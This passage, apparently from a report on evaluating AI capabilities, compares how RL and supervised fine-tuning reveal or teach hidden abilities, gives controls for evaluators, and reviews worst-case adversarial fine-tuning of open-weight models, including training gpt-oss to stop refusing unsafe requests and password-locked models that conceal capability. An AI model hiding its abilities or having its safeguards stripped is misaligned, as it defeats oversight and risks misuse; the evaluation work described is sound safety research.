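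The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on RL, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers understated the starting score, and in quite a few cases the model did worse after RL than the original did when properly tested. Shao's group gives an example in its own post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. A prompt of irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on coin tosses did.

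These explanations can all be partly true, and the debate is still open. Each implies that RL can produce a large gain without teaching the model any mathematics, but they have different implications for safety. A model that works better with code has a hidden capability, one that remembers the answers may not, and one that was only prompted badly had little hidden capability.

### How little training produces the gain

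SFT is more likely than RL to teach a new capability, because good demonstrations can contain skills that the model lacks. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. This version beat the base model at every value of k, so the demonstrations did more than raise the probability of solutions the base model could already find. An uplift from ordinary RL would therefore be better evidence of a hidden capability than an equal uplift from a large set of such demonstrations.

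The amount of training offers a clue to whether it revealed the capability or taught it. If training on one demonstration raises a score by 40 points across a varied test, it can't have taught all the knowledge the test requires. Shao and colleagues also report that RL on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points.

The number of demonstrations is a crude measure of how much information the training supplied, though. The locked models needed far more demonstrations when the answers were multiple-choice than when they were long. A letter from A to D carries at most two bits, so 300 letters carry at most 600 bits, and a single long program could carry about as much.

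Donoway and colleagues therefore measure information. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), is the number of bits of generally useful structure that the model absorbs from its training data. It is based on the loss, −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For n examples,

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. Each term measures how much worse the model was at that point than it would eventually become.

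Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits, and end with a loss of 0.3 bits after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.3 after ten examples and stays there, so its EDL is about 10 × 1.7 = 17 bits. The second improves at a steady rate throughout, so its loss averages 0.85 bits above the final level and its EDL is about 850 bits. Both have the same uplift, but the second had to absorb fifty times as much information, which suggests that training taught it the capability.

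An evaluator can check the EDL calculation by training the model on random labels. The model then learns nothing that helps on new questions, so EDL should be about zero however long the training lasts. *Bits That Count*, an experimental companion to the theory, reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. It tested several model families on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, and included controlled experiments that linked the difference to what the models knew beforehand.

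A related measure is the number of parameters trained. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text, so they can't contain much new knowledge, but they could hold an instruction to use knowledge stored elsewhere in the model.

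Neither measure provides a fixed threshold. EDL depends on the learning rate, the order of the examples and other training details, so it is most useful for comparing runs with the same settings. A small amount of information can also teach something simple, such as a new rule for combining skills the model already has. If a task involves both a format and a skill, the model usually learns the format first, which can produce an early jump that looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. A low figure is still useful for judging risk, because it means someone else could probably get the same performance with little data, whether the training revealed the capability or taught it.

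### Controls an evaluator can run

No single test separates revealed capabilities from taught ones, but several inexpensive controls can rule out particular explanations.

| Control | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Retest the untrained model with better prompts and a more forgiving answer checker | Uplift that disappears was a matter of format or prompting |
| Give the untrained model many attempts at each problem | Training didn't create the ability to solve problems that it already solves soundly |
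| Give the same training to a model known to lack the ability | An equal gain suggests that the training teaches the task or that the test is easy to exploit |
| Train on demonstrations with wrong answers, or with random rewards | Any gain that remains didn't come from correct content |
| Plot the score against the amount of training | An early jump suggests elicitation, and a long, steady rise suggests teaching |
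| Test on new items | A gain that disappears may have come from memorised questions |

Checking the format first makes sense because it requires no training. Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH-500, while Shao and colleagues measured it at 41.6% with a different setup. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template (the standard wrapping around a user's message) substantially lowered the scores of Qwen base models. The evaluator should therefore try the model with and without the template, include a few solved examples, allow enough tokens for a full answer, and accept correct answers in the wrong format. Chandak and colleagues recommend such fixes before crediting RL with a gain.

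For the test with many attempts, the evaluator should record results for each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the problems that the base model solved but the trained model did not, because the average can hide them. A second set of attempts from the base model shows how many problems switch between solved and unsolved by chance.

It is hard to find a suitable comparison model that lacks the ability. A much smaller model may fail to improve because it learns slowly, which doesn't show that the larger one already had the skill. The best control would be a model of the same size and design whose original training left out the relevant material, but outside evaluators rarely have one. An older model of similar size is more practical. If it gains as much as the model under test, the evaluator has good reason to suspect that the fine-tuning taught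 the skill or that the test is weak. If it gains nothing, the evidence for a hidden capability is only moderate.

Wrong-answer demonstrations should look like the correct ones but contain nothing that helps with the task, which is hard to ensure. Shao and colleagues suggest that their wrong-answer reward worked partly because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones and followed mostly correct reasoning. Pairing each question with the answer to a different question avoids this problem. The difference between the gains from correct and wrong demonstrations shows how much of the improvement depends on correct content. That improvement wasn't necessarily taught, because a correct demonstration can also reveal an ability that a wrong one leaves hidden.

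Random rewards serve the same purpose for RL. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using them to measure how much performance further training can bring out without feedback on correctness. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, and the results of training differed sharply depending on whether the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction alone can evidently call up relevant behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. If random rewards produce no gain, the evaluator learns little, because the capability may need a better training signal to appear.

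To plot a learning curve, the evaluator needs scores after one, two, four, eight and more demonstrations, or from closely spaced checkpoints in RL. A late jump in scores is hard to interpret. Donoway and colleagues show with a simple model that if a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge, progress can accelerate as the training data comes close to covering them all. In RL, a late jump may only mean that the model has just produced its first successful attempts.

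New test items should be written after the model's training data cutoff and kept out of the fine-tuning data. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can alter old items, but changing the numbers may not be enough. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems but stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. The completion test used on MATH-500 is also a quick check for memorised items.

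The controls won't always give consistent results. A model might fail every attempt before training, then improve greatly after four demonstrations that a similar model can't learn from. The quick gain suggests that the model already had the capability, and it is better evidence than the failures, which came from only one prompt. If the results remain mixed and the capability is dangerous, it is safer to assume that the untuned model has it. If that assumption is wrong, it leads to unnecessary safeguards, but wrongly assuming that the model lacks the capability could leave it available to anyone who finds a better prompt.

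## Scores outside the trained task

An evaluator can't always train a model on the task that matters. For example, the evaluator may be worried about long attacks on real networks but have reliable graders only for short hacking exercises. The evaluator then trains the model on the short exercises and tests it on a task closer to the real concern. The score depends on how much of the improvement carries over and how much the training has damaged other abilities. SFT and RL seem to differ in both respects, and researchers disagree about why.

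### New rules for a familiar task

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the first, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In the second, the model follows directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north", but the test required answers such as "slightly left". The researchers also tested changes in appearance by training on black cards and testing on red ones, and by training on routes in New York and testing on other cities.

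Every main run started from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT. The researchers then continued training with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. In the rows about directions, the scores are the share of individual steps the model got right.

| Task and change at the test | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
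| Cards as images, new card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new kind of directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new kind of directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL raised all six scores and SFT lowered all six. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept answering with compass directions. Worse navigation alone can't explain it, because picking at random from the six permitted moves would get about one step in six right. Chu and colleagues describe this failure in another heavily trained model, which kept following the training rule when the prompt gave a different one. An evaluator who saw only the 1.3% would badly underestimate what the model could do before the extra training.

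The two methods used the same amount of computing, but RL let the model try a problem several times and gave it feedback after each mistake, while the demonstrations for SFT were single correct answers. On the text version of the card game, RL with up to ten tries raised the score under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for RL with one try and the same computing. The researchers also ran SFT on transcripts that contained mistakes and feedback, and the score under the new rule still fell. They concluded that SFT itself, rather than the data, causes the memorisation. Several later studies dispute this.

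### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer to tasks less similar to the training task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, either by SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or by RL that rewarded correct final answers. They then tested the models on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning, and tasks that need little reasoning. The table shows the average for each category and some individual test scores. The SFT scores are for the model trained on long reasoning.

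| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, average of four tests | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| – LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| – ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |
| – IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
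| – HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

(The paper prints 60.0% as the RL model's average for other reasoning, but the four individual scores average 51.0%.)

SFT improved the mathematics scores almost as much as RL did, but made the model worse at coding and at following instructions. This may be partly because the model had learned to deliberate about everything. When Huan and colleagues asked the SFT model to write a resignation email, its response was full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They counted 158 tokens in that response that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 in the RL model's.

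The planning scores show that improvements on untrained tasks can be misleading too. The original model got 10.7% of these multiple-choice questions right, which is normally worse than guessing. After either kind of mathematics training, it got at least 65%. Mathematics problems don't teach much about planning, so the model could probably already answer many of these questions but failed to reason first or to answer in a form the scorer accepted. RL on biology questions could raise a biology score in the same way, through general practice at answering questions.

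Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 public models and found that the RL-trained ones generally transferred better. This evidence is weaker because the models differ in other ways. All the RL-trained models in their main comparison started from base models, while most of the SFT ones started from versions that had already learned to follow instructions, and so had more of that skill to lose. The two groups' results also overlapped somewhat. The RL-trained DAPO-Qwen-32B and the SFT-trained LIMO-32B lost about the same amount on tasks that need little reasoning, relative to their gains in mathematics.

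### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Machine-learning researchers call the loss of old abilities during new training "catastrophic forgetting". In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured it by training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They compared SFT and RL models at the same accuracy on the new task, using six older benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. As the models improved on the new task, their performance on these benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after the mathematics training. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

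Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) is the tuned model's, then

KL(tuned ‖ original) = sum over all answers y of q(y) × log₂(q(y) ÷ p(y))

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the tuned model gives more probability to answers that were unlikely under the original.

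Suppose the question is to name a prime number between 20 and 30. There are two correct answers, 23 and 29. The original model says 23 in 40% of its attempts, 29 in 10%, and something wrong in the other half. RL rewards both correct answers equally, so in the ideal case it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the correct ones. The model then says 23 in 80% of its attempts and 29 in 20%. If the demonstrations for SFT always say 29, the model ends up saying 29 every time. Both tuned models are always right, but they have moved by different amounts:

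- RL: 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 1 bit
- SFT on 29: 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits

The smallest shift that gives perfect accuracy here is one bit. SFT on demonstrations that always answer 23 would require a shift of 1.3 bits, so the distance depends on how closely the demonstrations match the answers the model already tends to give. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, RL finds the closest model among those that always answer correctly. Real neural networks don't fully meet the conditions of the proof, so for them the result describes a tendency.

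In the experiments with language models, the KL divergence on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers calculated it with the two models' roles swapped, which predicted forgetting slightly better. They also built a small image network, for which they could calculate the labels that required the least change. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on which answers the training teaches, and that SFT with suitable answers can avoid it.

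The researchers tested whether RL causes less forgetting because it uses the model's own answers or because it penalises wrong ones. They trained on the chemistry questions with a version of RL that rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones, and it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but took all its examples from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Expert iteration also trains on the model's own correct answers, so it probably causes less forgetting than SFT on answers from another source, although it collects fresh answers less often than RL does.

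Nobody has explained why a larger shift on one task should disrupt others. Shenfeld and colleagues say the relationship is untested at the scale of frontier models.

### Is SFT itself to blame?

A fair comparison would give both methods the same problems, amount of information and compute, and tune each equally well. The main studies each control for some of these factors.

| Study | Problems | Training answers | Computing |
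|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Same tasks and rules | Expert answers for SFT; the model's own attempts, with feedback, for RL | Equal by estimate |
| Huan and colleagues | Same | One solution per problem from a larger model for SFT; 16 attempts per problem for RL | About the same number of passes through the problems, but more computing for RL |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Same | Demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o for SFT on mathematics and chemistry; own attempts for RL | Not matched; many settings tried for both |
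| Hou and colleagues | Same | Number of training answers matched in the largest runs | Cost of the weight updates matched in those runs |

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that SFT has usually had worse data than RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other tasks, from science questions to planning. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. SFT on one correct solution per problem gave a lower average than RL, whether the solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained model. The RL-trained model's solutions gave better results than Qwen3-14B's, probably because they were closer to how the original model writes.

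Hou and colleagues then increased the amount of SFT data, because RL had used eight attempts at each problem and SFT only one solution. They could match about 138,000 of the RL attempts. When they matched the number of correct attempts, about 39,000, SFT came close to RL on the untrained tasks. When they added some 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total, SFT did as well as RL, perhaps because wrong solutions still contain useful steps. SFT on a mixture of 90% data from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than RL. The larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other subjects.

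The win for SFT is of limited use to an evaluator because most of the best data came from a model that had already gone through RL, so the evaluator would have to do the RL run first. Hou and colleagues also picked the best mixture by its scores on the same tests, which slightly favours SFT. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL scored 42.5%, and the best proportions differed from those for the first model. The study does show that SFT can transfer as well as RL when the training data has enough varied answers in a style close to the model's own.

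*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that SFT models seem to memorise because every training prompt gives the same instructions. If jacks always count as 10, the model can solve every training problem without reading the rule. When the researchers varied the instructions and included written reasoning in the demonstrations, SFT matched or exceeded RL on their decision-making tasks. Chu and colleagues' extra SFT experiment varied the quality of the attempts but not the rule, so its result doesn't rule out this explanation. But RL training in their study also used only one rule and still improved performance under the new one, so narrow prompts seem to harm SFT more than RL.

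The choice of training problems may also matter. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images and, in Hou and colleagues' summary, attributes part of RL's advantage to automatically selecting problems of medium difficulty. GRPO gets no training signal from problems that the model always or never solves, while SFT trains on every demonstration. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that dropping the problems the model had never solved during RL improved SFT's results on other tasks, even though it left less training data.

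The learning rate is another possible cause. Huan and colleagues used a rate fifty times higher for SFT than for RL, and higher rates generally change a model more. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of rates for the two methods and SFT still caused more forgetting. But their lowest SFT rate was ten times the rate Huan and colleagues used for RL. The SFT runs on password-locked models used much lower rates than either study, so a careful elicitation run might cause less forgetting than these comparisons suggest.

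Hou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues which found that SFT on long reasoning can improve performance in other subjects, depending on the length of training, the quality of the data and the model's initial capability. Running RL after SFT doesn't reliably restore abilities lost during SFT. Some studies report that it did, but in Chu and colleagues' navigation task it couldn't restore the performance of a checkpoint whose accuracy under the new rule had already fallen below 1%. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work which found that some methods had appeared to beat SFT followed by RL only because of bugs in the training code.

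The evidence suggests that SFT often transfers poorly to other tasks, and can significantly harm performance on them, when it uses one answer per problem, demonstrations from a stronger model and the same prompt throughout. This is the kind of SFT an evaluator is most likely to run. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

### Telling damage from inability

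Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of long hacking exercises. The evaluator then trains it with SFT on short exercises, and its score on the long ones drops to 18%. The original 30% is still a lower bound on the model's ability. If the evaluator hadn't tested the model before training, they would have only the 18% score and might mistake damage from the training for a lack of ability.

To find out what went wrong, the evaluator can run the original and tuned models on a few unrelated tests, such as general knowledge, coding and instruction following. The pattern of score changes suggests an explanation, which the evaluator then needs to check.

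| Score on the task of interest | Scores on unrelated tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | General damage, or answers in the wrong form |
| Falls | Steady | A habit from training that conflicts with this task |
| Rises | Rise by a similar amount | General practice at answering |
| Rises | Steady | A skill that the two tasks share |
| Steady | Fall | No transfer, or a gain that the damage cancels out |

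Answers in the wrong form are the easiest problem to check for, using the same prompt and scoring fixes as for an untrained model. A score well below the guessing rate strongly suggests this problem. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, Hou and colleagues' model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. The original model scored 9.2%, about what guessing would give, and the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. Lost knowledge alone can't explain a score as low as 1.1%, so the SFT model more likely stopped giving answers that the scorer could parse.

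This also affects comparisons of averages. RL raised the average score in Hou and colleagues' study by 10 points. About 8 of those points came from three of the twelve tests, and the original model had scored below 25% on each of the three. If it scored badly because of how it answered, much of RL's apparent transfer may come from fixing that problem.

If the answers are well formed, the evaluator can test each saved checkpoint on the task of interest. If the score rises and later falls while the training score keeps improving, training has probably damaged the model, and the earlier checkpoint gives the better estimate. The evaluator can also train the damaged model briefly on a harmless subject in the same format as the test. If its score quickly recovers, the ability was still there. Otherwise, the earlier training may have destroyed it, but the original model's score is unaffected.

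Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models represent random paragraphs from Wikipedia, because a low benchmark score can reflect a mismatch in format rather than lost ability. The RL model scored 0.94 for similarity to the original and the SFT model 0.56, where 1 means that the representations have the same structure. This suggests that SFT had changed more than the format of the answers, although a changed representation doesn't prove that the model has lost a particular skill. An outside evaluator needs access to the model's internals for this check, but needs only the probabilities of its answers to calculate the KL divergence, which can serve as an early warning during training.

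The evaluator needs a second training run on an unrelated subject to interpret a rise in the score. Suppose RL on short hacking exercises raises the score on long ones from 30% to 45%, and an equally long RL run on school mathematics, from the same starting point, raises it to 42%. Most of the gain then has little to do with hacking. It still counts towards what the model can do, and it suggests the original score was too low because the model was answering badly. If the mathematics run instead leaves the score at 30%, the short exercises probably brought out or taught something specific to hacking.

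## One tested variant among many

An evaluator who trains a model on short hacking exercises has picked one set of exercises, one training method and one length of training. Other people could choose differently and get a more capable model, and if the weights are public, nobody can stop them. The evaluator therefore has to consider how much they can infer from one tuned model's score about the models that others could build from the same weights.

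### Counting the variants

A *variant* is a model that someone could make from given weights by a particular choice of training data, method, grader, budget, settings (such as the learning rate) and tools. The released model is itself a variant, with no further training. Let S(v) be the true score of variant v on a task, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar test items. Capability in the wider sense, at a given budget B, is then

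C(B) = the highest S(v) among all variants v that cost at most B

A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so C(B) never falls as the budget grows. If long training damages a model, whoever trained it can go back to an earlier checkpoint or the original weights.

Even a coarse list of choices gives many variants. Suppose an evaluator considers four mixtures of training data, three methods (SFT, RL, and SFT followed by RL), five budgets and three sets of tools (none, a web browser, and a browser with a terminal). That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 variants for a single task. Adding a second grader for the two methods that use rewards raises the number to 300, and trying three learning rates for each variant raises it to 900.

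Variants that differ only in training budget can share a run, so an evaluator who saves checkpoints at the smaller budgets can cover the original 180 variants with 36 runs. Changing the tools only at the test reduces this to 12 runs, but the model then gets no practice with the tools during training, and it may need that practice to benefit from them.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also lists ways to change a model without training it, including removing some of its weights, storing weights at lower precision and merging it with another model. Casper and colleagues note that research on tampering has mostly studied fine-tuning, and that researchers measure what an attack requires in several ways, such as training steps, computing or effort. The choice of measure matters because even if a model's safeguards survive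 thousands of training steps, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting the training data might be harder for an attacker, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

One way to make budgets concrete is to describe who might have them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of actor. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, jointly produced the framework.

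| Actor | Means of changing the model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, with no change to the weights |
| Skilled developers | LoRA, other public fine-tuning methods and model editing on a single machine |
| Professional teams | Full fine-tuning, model editing and the engineering of agents |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, private data and computing comparable to a developer's |

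An evaluator could estimate C(B) separately for each row, but Tse and colleagues warn that the rows aren't independent, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Copying the variant costs almost nothing, even if it was expensive to make. For an open model, the relevant budget is therefore that of the best-equipped group willing to share its work, even if the evaluator is mainly worried about people with few resources.

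### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

The main published attempt to estimate C(B) for an open model is the study of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The seven-figure computing budget in the study is the imagined attacker's, not the cost of the researchers' own runs. The researchers tried to produce the most capable variant rather than cover the range of possible ones. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models at its highest reasoning setting and the RL methods that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

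They started with RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA if the settings were slightly adjusted. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while working on questions and exercises from several sources. They made some of the exercises to improve its ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts.

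The table compares the tuned model with a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse and with three rival open models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with rival open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
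| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher by a statistically significant margin |

The tuned model beat the experts on long answers but still scored below their 54% baseline at finding errors in published protocols, even though the training targeted that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser.

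Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Training the model on biology without giving it a browser would probably have produced a noticeably lower score. Their explanation also suggests that people with budgets far below seven figures could get part of the uplift, because removing refusals from an open model is cheap. The browsing gains may be harder to copy, since they came partly from data that OpenAI had built for its own research product.

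In cybersecurity, the same general approach achieved very little. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly from competitions for high-school and college students, and gave it a terminal and a browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. They also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, where it had to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model, including o3, scored zero there without hints, so those results can't show whether one variant is better than another.

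The two sources of improvement in biology, removing refusals and browsing, contributed little here. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that 264 hacking challenges did little to improve them.

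The researchers then tried SFT on successful transcripts from an internal model that preceded o3, but it brought no improvement. In case the style was the problem, they also had gpt-oss reword the transcripts before training, which didn't help either. In another experiment, the model proposed several next steps at each point and chose the one it judged best. According to the paper, none of the added methods improved the score by more than four percentage points.

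More attempts could raise the score further, but only in large numbers. To estimate how many, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the inferred chance of success on one attempt and α allows for the fact that repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, then 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. The researchers call this a naive estimate. They think so many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who is searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same budget can therefore buy different capabilities depending on where the attacker uses the model.

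### What the study left untested

The gpt-oss study gives fairly good evidence that more of the same training wouldn't have helped much with hacking, but less evidence about different approaches. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software. Their tools were also basic. Earlier work had improved hacking performance with systems in which a model delegates parts of a task to other agents, and an attacker with a seven-figure budget could build one.

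The researchers also didn't continue the model's original training on biology texts, which an attacker might do to restore knowledge that OpenAI had tried to leave out. Some indirect evidence suggests that this might not bring quick gains. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability, and the two did about equally well on biology tests after the researchers removed refusals from both. However, a comparison of two different models can't settle the question.

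Comparing a fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals exaggerated its lead. This doesn't weaken the claim that its release added little to what was already available, because a small lead over untuned rivals would probably have been even smaller if they had received the same training. But the comparison can't show how dangerous the rivals already were.

The other part of OpenAI's argument was that tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of its safety framework. In biology, a model at that level could meaningfully help novices create known threats. This argument requires a stronger model with a known risk level, and open models have since moved closer to the frontier. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese company Moonshot claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 outperforms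 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, although it trails the top closed models in general. The developer of such a model may have no stronger system to compare it with on the tasks where it leads.

### Open-weight practice in 2026

Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models included no tests of modified versions. To their knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only such model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Later releases may have changed this.

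Tse and colleagues propose that developers routinely run worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning, which they treat as a necessary step. Under their framework, developers should consider "a distribution of possible downstream model variants" before release and test again after a significant change in the training data, the training methods or the model's tools. Models well below the frontier can have simpler evaluations, which would spare small developers the cost of a study like OpenAI's.

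The framework also describes how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in a controlled setting, then more users got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations. The hosted stage matters because a developer can still withdraw a hosted model. Outsiders can also use this stage to build variants that the developer hasn't thought of, but only if they are allowed to fine-tune the model, not just prompt it.

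Businesses that download an open model may not receive the version that the developer tested. In guidance reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a business that checked only performance would miss the change. They recommend using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the original before testing how the model behaves.

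### When the best score is partly luck

Testing more variants brings the evaluator closer to C(B), but it also creates a statistical error. Suppose ten variants are equally good, each with a true score of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 items. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Some variants will score above 50% by luck and others below it. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 5 percentage points, the best variant will therefore score about 50 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 58% on average, although none is truly better than 50%. This overestimate grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of items.

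| Variants tested, all with a true score of 50% | Expected best score, 100 items | Expected best score, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |
| 180 | 63.5% | 54.3% |

The error is usually smaller than this because the variants answer the same items and tend to get the same ones right or wrong. If half of the variance in their scores is shared, the expected best of ten on 100 items is about 55%.

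The remedy, as with checkpoints, is to choose the variant on one set of items and measure its score on another. In the example, the winner would then score 50% on average, as it should. Wallace and colleagues did this in cybersecurity, using the public benchmark Cybench to decide when to stop training and keeping the professional challenges for the final test. The final test must not be used to make any choice, including the choice of prompt, tools or checkpoint. An evaluator who looks at the final test, tries two more variants and tests again is using it for selection.

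A separate test doesn't ensure that the evaluator picked the best variant. Suppose nine of ten variants have a true score of 50% and the tenth has a true score of 55%. With 100 selection items and independent errors, the tenth will score highest only about a third of the time, so the evaluator will report about 52% on average. Selection noise therefore pulls the reported score below the best variant's true score when the final test uses new items, whereas reusing the selection items inflates the reported score. The lower score can still serve as a lower bound on the best variant's true score. To reduce this shortfall, the evaluator can retest the three or four highest-scoring variants on more selection items before choosing one for the final test.

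### Giving every model the same training

An evaluator can compare models fairly by training all of them on the task before testing any. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this because some models have already been trained more than others on the kind of task a benchmark tests, so a model can beat a better one just by being more familiar with the test. When they fine-tuned every model on the same relevant data, many reported cases of abilities seeming to emerge suddenly in certain models largely disappeared.

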